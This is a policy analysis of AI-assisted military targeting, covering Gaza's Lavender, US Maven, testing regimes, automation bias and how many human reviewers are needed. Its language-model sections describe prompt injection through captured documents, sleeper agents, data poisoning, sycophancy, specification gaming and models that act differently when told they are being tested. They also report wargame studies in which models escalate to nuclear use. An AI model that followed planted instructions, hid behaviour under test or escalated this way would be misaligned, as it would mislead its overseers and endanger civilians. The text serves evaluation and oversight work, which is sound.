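The IDF rejected the report. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using AI that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and said its information systems were tools for analysts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites this response alongside the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of the process. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room".

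Later reporting supports part of each account. Dwoskin's sources said that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites Dwoskin in concluding that the story of seconds-long decisions was "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But Dwoskin also reports that at the start of the war the army cut the corroboration it required for a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at times the only check was that the target was male. It seems most likely that checking varied a lot between units and weeks, and that some strikes got almost none.

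Staffing figures suggest that a 20-second check would have been a decision about priorities rather than an unavoidable result of too few staff. Dwoskin puts about 300 soldiers in the target centre, which was staffed around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 hours for the roughly 430 targets that the army was striking daily, or more than five hours per target. This is only a rough guide, because the soldiers had other work to do and other headquarters also produced targets.

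### What the software got wrong and what commanders chose

A ministry studying Gaza needs to separate software errors from human decisions, because better software can reduce only the errors. If Lavender gave a high score to a man with no link to Hamas, that was a software error. Commanders set the cut-off score and decided how many corroborating sources to require, whether to attack people at home and how many bystander deaths to allow.

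The number of civilian deaths permitted per target rose sharply. Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told Dwoskin that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for one high-level terrorist. In the Gaza war it grew to about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, according to soldiers' testimonies to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, while The New York Times put the number at 20. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* quotes Abraham's finding that the army had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to target a battalion or brigade commander. The IDF says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict and its AI tools have, if anything, reduced collateral damage.

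These figures were upper limits, and treating them as averages would be wrong. If the army had killed 15 civilians for each of Lavender's 37,000 names, 555,000 civilians would have died. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded just over 72,000 war deaths by February 2026, including fighters.

Even so, the ceiling can matter much more than the error rate. Suppose a force bombs 100 marked men at home, ten of them are not militants, and each strike also kills four relatives. The strikes kill 410 civilians: the ten men, their 40 relatives and the 360 relatives of real militants. Perfect software would spare 50 of them. A rule against bombing family homes would spare all 400 relatives, and also the ten men if the force discovered its mistakes before attacking them elsewhere.

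This question came up again in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say in *‘NAZA’* that 24 soldiers described calculating how many innocent people were likely to die in each house and then approving the bombing. They conclude that the killing was intentional. Zehavi, in *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage*, replies that the film misreads careful efforts to prevent civilian casualties. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, objects that the estimates were inputs to operational decisions and not the decisions themselves. If Grobman is right, commanders made the decisions, and a more accurate estimate would not by itself have changed how many civilian deaths they were willing to accept.

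The software may still have made a difference. Ben Daniel argues that the government already wanted destruction on this scale and that AI supplied enough targets to carry it out, while making each strike look like a separate, legally defensible decision. "Accuracy is not the same as restraint", Ben Daniel writes, because a more precise weapon can become a reason to use force more often. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who have analysed Lavender, take a similar view of its design in an interview with Kurz (2026), *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*. The expected-harm formula fits this argument fairly well, since software that lowers the share of false nominations can still increase total harm if it raises the number of nominations by a larger factor.

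### Old data, unfamiliar conditions and repeated mistakes

An average error rate also hides why the errors happen, and the cause largely determines who gets hurt.

A record can be correct when an analyst enters it and wrong by the time of the strike. A Lavender source quoted by Common Dreams said that most of the mistakes came from phones that suspects had passed to a son, a brother or a stranger. The software kept following the phone after someone else had it. Abraham and Szor report that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. The strike on the school in Minab also reportedly began with an out-of-date record.

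This kind of error can harm anyone who has since moved into the building or picked up the phone, along with anyone near them. A more accurate model would not protect them, because the software may be working as its makers intended. Only the intelligence staff who keep the records can fix the problem. A trial on freshly checked data won't reveal the problem, so the error rate from such a trial is a minimum.

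Targeting software can fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Maven's algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and in 2021 and 2022 the Americans cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. In Somalia, according to Lawfare, special operators found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it, though later versions sometimes helped them spot people and vehicles. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. An enemy can also try to deceive the software, and that needs separate tests.

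The system's confidence score may not show when it is wrong. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An officer who used that score to decide which target nominations to check would have skipped many of the wrong ones.

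Software that analyzes text can fail in the same way. Dwoskin reports that Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that the Israeli software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the language tools did not understand important slang. In 2021, Gospel's training data reportedly had plenty of examples of targets but lacked the objects that analysts had examined and rejected, because the army had thrown those records away. That gap is likely to raise the share of harmless objects that the system flags, which caused most of the errors in the base-rate example.

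Some of the harm from this kind of error falls on soldiers, since a launcher that the software misses can fire at them. The rest falls on civilians, especially those whose vehicles, speech or daily habits were rare in the training data or who resemble the examples of targets.

A flawed method can repeat the same mistake across many targets. Dwoskin describes a unit that had to estimate how many civilians remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts used the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were in the district, then divided that estimate by the district's normal population. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method did not account for phones that were off or out of battery, or for children without phones. It also did not directly measure how many people were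 in a particular building, since a district could be three-quarters empty while one house in it was full of displaced relatives. Human Rights Watch (2024) has examined whether cell-tower data is accurate enough for military decisions at all.

An average error rate would hide the risk of many estimates being wrong at once. If 50 buildings each have their own analyst, and each analyst has an independent 10% chance of making a badly wrong estimate, about five estimates will be bad, and it is almost impossible for all 50 to be. If one formula covers all 50 buildings and has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, the expected number of bad estimates is still five, but there is a 90% chance that none are bad and a 10% chance that all 50 are. A commander who has seen the good outcome several times may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the method is safe.

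This error affects everyone who shares the feature that misleads the software, such as all the residents of one district. Fortune reported that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers, which could lead the software to treat rescue workers' habits as signs of militancy. Reviewers who see one case at a time can't easily notice such a pattern. In Israel this was harder still, because reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

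Correcting the formula behind a repeated error corrects every later case, which is an advantage over scattered human mistakes. To benefit, a force has to group its rejected nominations by the rule or data source that produced them and look for a group that is much too large.

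## Testing the system and the language models inside it

Test and evaluation means running trials to find out whether a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI in the US Air Force, distinguishes developmental testing, which checks a product against its technical specification and contract, from operational testing, which looks at tactics and ways of using it. Targeting software can meet its specification and still fail in use, for example because the contract describes clear photographs but in wartime tired officers have to use the software in fog and against decoys.

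A buyer needs evidence of how the system performs on recent local data, in bad weather and under deception, in the hands of its users, and after each software update. The ministry should set the pass marks before the trials start, because it will be tempted to lower them once it has seen the results. The pass marks below are illustrative.

### Recent data from the place of use

The first trial should use material that the supplier has never seen and that was collected recently in the area where the force expects to fight. Probasco and colleagues point out that software for predicting shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. War probably changes habits at least as much as the pandemic did.

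Someone has to establish the truth about every test case without seeing the software's answer. For a vehicle in a photograph, a sharper image or a visit to the site may show what it is. It is much harder to establish whether a particular man belongs to an armed group. If the ministry can't establish membership for a few hundred people, it can't test software that scores individuals, which is a good reason not to buy that function.

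To pass, a system might have to find at least 85% of real launchers and wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless objects. Because of the base-rate problem, the trial needs about the same mix of targets and harmless objects as at the front. A supplier's demonstration may have the wrong mix, or use pictures from a training ground that already appears in the software's training data.

The trial also has to be large enough. Suppose the software sees 300 harmless objects and flags none of them. If its true rate of wrong flags were 1% and its errors were independent, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting that result. The trial is fairly good evidence against a rate much above 1%, but it can't rule out 1% itself. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, a 1% rate produced 95 false nominations.

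After n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the plausible maximum from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Independence between trials matters a lot. Three hundred frames from one drone flight show the same village in the same light, so they may be worth little more than a single trial, though a supplier would still present them as 300 successes.

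### Bad weather and deception

The ministry should ask for separate results for each condition, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If software is right about 95% of objects in clear weather and 30% in fog, and a tenth of the test images show fog, its average is 88.5%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure to a country with foggy winters, even though the software would be wrong about most objects in fog.

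The system passes if it reaches a minimum score in every condition where the force will use it. If it falls short in snow, for example, the ministry could still accept it, provided the system stops nominating targets when it snows and users know about this limit.

Testing whether the system can be deceived requires a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to fool the software. It might use decoys, camouflage and false radio signals to hide real launchers or to make a civilian bus look like one. To pass, the system should miss no more than an agreed share of real targets, and the red team should fail to get any protected site through the checks as a target. Suppliers sometimes offer to demonstrate resistance to deception themselves, but they would then choose the tricks, so the red team should work for the ministry and be free to try anything an enemy could afford.

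### The human and the machine together

Accurate software can still make a headquarters worse at its job if people stop checking its output (automation bias). The third trial should therefore give two similar groups of officers the same cases and time limit, but only one should use the software. The organisers should plant false nominations among the cases. A pass might require that officers using the software approve no larger share of false targets than the other group and reject at least nine in ten of the planted nominations.

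If the ministry plans to process 200 nominations a day, the trial has to run at that pace for several days. A demonstration usually lasts an hour, and the operator is often an engineer who knows which questions the software answers well.

The Patriot air-defence system shows why this trial matters even for mature equipment. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that Patriot had one narrow job and decades of testing behind it. Its largely automatic mode had conditioned operators to trust it, and a Pentagon review found that they had no way to question the sensors when the system's assumptions failed.

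### After each update

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Retraining a neural network can change a huge number of its internal settings at once, so the supplier can't list which behaviours stayed the same. A new version can also make fewer errors overall but more of the serious ones. For example, an old version might wrongly flag 200 harmless objects, including 4 buses. If its replacement wrongly flags only 150, but 40 of them are buses, bus passengers face ten times the risk.

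A one-off test soon goes out of date because the system keeps changing. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for adopting new frontier models (the most capable ones available) within 30 days of release, and a presidential order in June pressed for the same speed. A test can also go out of date when the model is given new standing instructions or access to another database. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration* describes COA-GPT, a research tool for battle planning whose designers can swap components without rebuilding the rest. This is convenient for research, but in service each swap would create an untested combination.

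A new version should pass only if it does at least as well as the old one on every important group of cases, such as buses, ambulances and each type of launcher. The ministry needs a fixed set of secret cases to compare versions, and some new cases for each test in case the supplier has learned what the fixed set contains. A supplier can mislead the ministry by quoting the previous version's results, or a better score on a public benchmark that has little to do with targeting.

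Refusing updates is unsafe because the old version keeps its known faults, so retesting needs to be easy. Computers can rerun the stored cases overnight, and the ministry can repeat the trial with officers when an update noticeably changes what the officers see. The old version stays in service until the new one passes.

### What language models add

An image recogniser has a short list of possible outputs, such as "tank" or "truck", so testers can count its errors. A language model can answer almost any question in fluent prose, which makes its failures more varied and harder to spot.

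*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists seven technical failures. According to the memo, experiments have shown all seven in frontier models, and these failures "could plausibly" affect military operations. Its examples of how they might affect targeting are inferences, not experimental results.

| Failure | Kind of behaviour seen in experiments | What it might do in targeting (inference) |
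|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A model learns subtle errors that are hard to find later | An enemy plants errors in a military model |
| Misleading inputs | A model misjudges material made to fool it | False sensor data leads to a wrong identification |
| Sleeper agents | Hidden behaviour survives safety training until a trigger appears | A model nominates allied forces |
| Specification gaming | A model does well on the measure but misses its purpose | A model favours low-value targets that are easy to confirm |
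| Goal misgeneralisation | A goal learned in training works badly in new settings | A model trained on doctrine fails against irregular tactics |
| Agreeable answers (sycophancy) | A model tells users what they want to hear | A model plays down expected civilian harm |
| Escalation | Models choose forceful options in simulated crises | A model recommends attacks with dangerous political effects |

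The memo gives no failure rates, so nobody can calculate from it how often a targeting system would fail in these ways. But a buyer can test for several of these failures fairly cheaply.

Planted inputs are a particular problem for language models, which receive instructions and evidence as the same kind of text. A captured document might contain a hidden instruction to ignore a certain unit, and the model might follow it. This is called prompt injection. Testers can hide such instructions in a sample of files and count how often the output changes. Poisoned training data and sleeper agents are much harder to find this way because testers would have to guess the trigger.

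To test whether the model shifts its answers toward what the commander wants, the ministry can ask for the same civilian-harm estimate many times and mention in half of the requests that the commander is keen to strike. If the estimates in that half are lower on average, the model is shifting its answers.

Language models also invent things and present them confidently, a failure missing from the memo's list. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and up to 94% of questions about things that do not exist. A model in a targeting cell should have less reason to guess because it works from supplied reports, so these figures are not estimates of its error rate. A good test is to ask the model for the location of an enemy unit that the testers have made up. The ministry should also require a link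 from each claim to the original record, and testers should open the links, because a model can cite a real document that does not support the claim.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All of these tests rely on the model behaving the same way in a trial as in service. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In the experiment, 20 language models played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated every scenario ten times in each of two conditions, for 12,800 ratings in all. The conditions differed only in one added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

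That sentence cut average willingness to start the war from about 21 points to 7, and every model's average fell. One version of Gemini went from 27 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This changed mainly because models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian victims did not clearly increase overall.

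The experiment does not show that the models were deceiving anyone. The added sentence was unusually blunt, and the phrase "human values" could have acted as an instruction about how to answer. Chupilkin acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of individual words. Still, a ministry that announces a safety test may get safer answers than its officers will get later. It should mix some unlabelled test cases into ordinary work and compare the results with those from the announced test.

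### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied escalation more than any other failure of language models in military settings. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes early experiments in which eight imaginary nations interacted for 14 simulated days. One language model ran all eight nations in each game, and the researchers compared five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

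All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers caution that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. Another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine*, compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. These models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models.

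The best-known recent experiment is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The roughly 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

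GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A buyer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very restrained.

The 95% figure sounds worse than it is, for a few reasons:

- It counts any game with at least one nuclear strike, and the games were long. By the count in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose such strikes in at most 11% of its actions. An average game had about 31 actions. If each had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would contain at least one.
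- The rules rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.
- Random accidents could make an action more extreme than the one a model had chosen. They caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third.

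Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadline games used different scenarios from the others.

A much larger study is more reassuring about nuclear use but more worrying about consistency. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models. They varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. The work came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells language-model software to armed forces. In the crisis scenarios, nuclear use made up under 2% of each model's answers. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

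All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and something non-nuclear on others. An officer who asks once can't know that asking again might produce a very different answer. Consistency alone isn't enough, since the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

The answers also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because the two countries' real policies differ. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether experts would answer more consistently than the models.

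Other experiments confirm that a prompt's emphasis and language can change how models respond. In the Greenland game in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models faced the same final decision and only the language changed. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Members of an alliance who ask the same question in different languages might therefore get different advice.

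### Is a simulation anything like a staff?

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between language models produce evidence about the models but very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. In a real headquarters, a model might draft options, but planners would rewrite them, a lawyer would question them and a commander could reject them. Panda and Reddie also expect models to escalate, because the public texts used to train them are full of threats and deterrence theory. Those texts rarely include leaders' private doubts about using nuclear weapons.

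The games themselves may also cause some of the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a small game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the models set their own aims and described their moves freely, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons. The study had only a few runs of each version and no menu of moves like Payne's, so it could not show which features of the earlier games had contributed to escalation.

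They reply to Panda and Reddie that AI will probably inform national security decisions, so its behaviour under stress is worth studying in its own right. This reply is convincing for a buyer, because the model's behaviour is part of what the ministry is buying. Headquarters also work with explicit objectives and deadlines, the two conditions that seemed to prompt escalation. A model asked to rank targets could put an early-warning radar near the top for sound tactical reasons, although the enemy might interpret the radar's destruction as the start of a nuclear attack.

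But the objection does limit what a ministry can conclude. None of the model-only games measures how often a staff would follow bad advice, so the ministry can infer almost nothing from Payne's 95% about the chance of a real nuclear strike. A better experiment would give the same crisis to many similar staffs, show half of them the model's options, and compare the orders the two groups issue. The ministry should vary the deadline and the wording of the objective, and ask the model the same question several times.

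### Agents that offer options within seconds

In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. An agent here is software, usually built on a language model, that can use other programs and carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each. These agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are among the suppliers.

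The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and it promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

Agents are harder to test than a model that answers one question, partly because mistakes accumulate. If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it gets all 20 right only about 82% of the time. Some mistakes will not matter, and later steps may correct others. But an agent that skips a database early on can produce a list of options that looks complete when it isn't. Testers need a record of every search the agent made and every result it discarded, as well as the final list.

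The trial should also time the whole process, including the human check, which a supplier's advertised speed may leave out. If the system produces options in five seconds but an officer needs 30 minutes to check them, a decision takes about 30 minutes.

### Who can do the testing

Even the United States lacks enough people and methods to test these systems. Kane and Chaudhry write that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The office's last two directors warned in War on the Rocks that many of its most experienced civilian testers were leaving. A separate Pentagon office for responsible AI started to develop clearer test procedures in spring 2026 but then lost staff too.

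Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon relies on suppliers' own benchmarks, and that nobody inside or outside Maven can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but both writers want the military to adopt AI faster. They argue that commanders will use only systems that have passed a test they trust. FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise finds that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

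Congress has tried to fix this. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act, orders the Pentagon to set up a team that will write common standards and procedures for testing AI models. It sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on each area of AI use |
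| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and pass its work to a successor |

"Major" systems include those that support military operations, have at least 500 users a year, and would cause serious harm if compromised, so Maven almost certainly qualifies. Even if it is on schedule, Maven's assessment could come almost two years after the first strikes on Iran. In August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had missed the first deadline and had not set up the team.

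The law puts the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in charge of the team. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in late November that this officer's organisation had become the Super Intelligence Office and that its website now listed only two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, and an anonymous source suggested that several other senior posts were empty. The House Armed Services Committee has drafted provisions for next year's act that would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

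A ministry outside the United States can't rely on American testing, because even a complete US assessment would not cover its terrain, language or officers, and might describe a version of the software that the supplier had since replaced. The ministry could share a laboratory and a red team with allies, but it would need its own recent data and staff for the trials. The staff have to be in place before the software arrives, and the ministry should count their salaries as part of the system's cost for as long as the supplier keeps updating it.

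## Giving human reviewers the time and means to disagree

Even a system that has passed its trials will nominate some false targets, and the force relies on human reviewers to catch them. Their approval is a real check only if they have:

- enough time to examine the evidence for each nomination
- independent information, meaning evidence that the software neither produced nor used
- the competence to judge the target and to know where the software tends to fail
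- the freedom to refuse without a penalty.

Reviewers who lack the time and means to disagree can start approving out of habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of a radiation-treatment machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. These rarely meant anything, so operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses. The operator could have stopped, but the messages did little to help the operator tell a dangerous fault from a harmless one.

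Reviewers can also reject a machine's advice when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion and is the reverse of automation bias. A reviewer who refused every nomination would let no false targets through, but would also reject every real one. A ministry therefore has to measure both how often reviewers wrongly accept advice and how often they wrongly reject it.

### The West Point experiment

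The most direct evidence on how soldiers treat advice from AI comes from West Point. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets an aircraft-identification test in May 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who took the same test in 2022. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

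In most rounds, participants then received advice and could keep or change their answer. On screen, the researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice would be right.

The study measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could have made this mistake. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. These rates are closer to what a ministry needs to know, although they leave out participants who had already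 made the same mistake as the AI.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this is weak evidence of distrust, or that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. The figure counts everyone who didn't change their answer, which seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but reviewers who hear only that a system has passed extensive tests may also rely on it in conditions that the tests didn't cover, so a ministry has to be careful about what it tells them.

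Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI probably explain the cadets' better results, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians got 52%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Some civilians may have made less effort. The gap in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, but neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice. A ministry therefore can't assume that a course on AI would make its officers perform like the cadets.

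The experiment also differs from wartime targeting. The participants were cadets, not serving officers, and they took a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, with no combat, fatigue or risk of killing anyone. Public experience of AI changed a lot in the three years between the two samples. The test couldn't detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Perhaps most importantly, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting reviewer usually sees the software's nomination first. This order may have made the results look better than they would be in a headquarters.

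The civilians came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which tested about 1,000 adults in each of the nine countries. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The advice was right about half the time, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Among people who did badly during practice, those who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad.

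If training works the same way, a short introduction to AI could make officers rely on it more without teaching them to notice its failures. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than training anyone. They also found that people who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. Practice at identifying targets without the software may therefore be as useful as lessons about the software.

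CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination and that their units be certified regularly. The examination should include plenty of cases in which the software is wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that in tests, including some in healthcare, experts working with AI often struggled to recognise its mistakes and recover from them.

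### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats when an Iran Air passenger jet took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, tracked the airliner accurately. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that an operator had picked up a momentary military identification code, possibly from another aircraft, and announced an F-14 fighter. Aegis showed the airliner climbing throughout, but in the 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The ship then shot the airliner down, killing everyone on board.

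In the inquiry file on the disaster, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis supplied correct data on height and speed, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Some later accounts contradict this by treating the disaster as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct identification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

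The captain had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the battle with the boats took up much of the captain's attention.

Several people agreed that the aircraft was hostile, but their agreement added little independent information. Three crew members supported the report that it was descending, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion separately. The captain also asked a higher headquarters to approve the attack, but it had no time to verify the ship's report. Its commander agreed largely because the Vincennes crew had identified the aircraft as an F-14, so the second approval repeated the crew's mistake.

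Another American warship nearby, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft was not a threat, and two members of its crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian civilian flight. One of them remembered reporting this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

The crew of Vincennes had expected an attack that weekend, and the inquiry concluded that one operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation, which it called "scenario fulfillment". The ship's display may have made the mistake harder to notice. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would let other people notice a mistaken report.

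One officer on the Vincennes did jump up and say "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, and the attack went ahead. The officer was free to object, but no one was obliged to stop and check. In a targeting cell, a reviewer's doubt should hold up a nomination until someone answers it with evidence. A force under immediate attack may need an exception, and the captain believed the ship was in that position.

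The inquiry said that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. But more trust in machines would not always help, since the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had trusted theirs too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Aegis and Patriot, which have very similar automatic functions. Navy training had sailors do much of the identification themselves and warned them that equipment could fail. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Army training relied on rote drills.

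In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in a mode that required human confirmation, and a person confirmed the wrong target. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist quoted by Breaking Defense, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

### How many reviewers are enough

A headquarters that receives 1,000 target nominations a day and wants a reviewer to spend 30 minutes on each needs 500 analyst-hours a day, or 50 people on ten-hour shifts. To cover all seven days with people who each work five, it has to employ 70. With only ten people on shift, each nomination gets six minutes. One officer reported that some checks in Gaza took 20 seconds, and at that rate a single person could approve all 1,000 in under six hours.

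Fifty is a minimum, because it leaves no time for breaks, handovers or questions to other units. The 30 minutes should be an average. A reviewer might need only five minutes to confirm a launcher in a clear image taken an hour ago, but just finding a second source for a building with an old record could take much longer.

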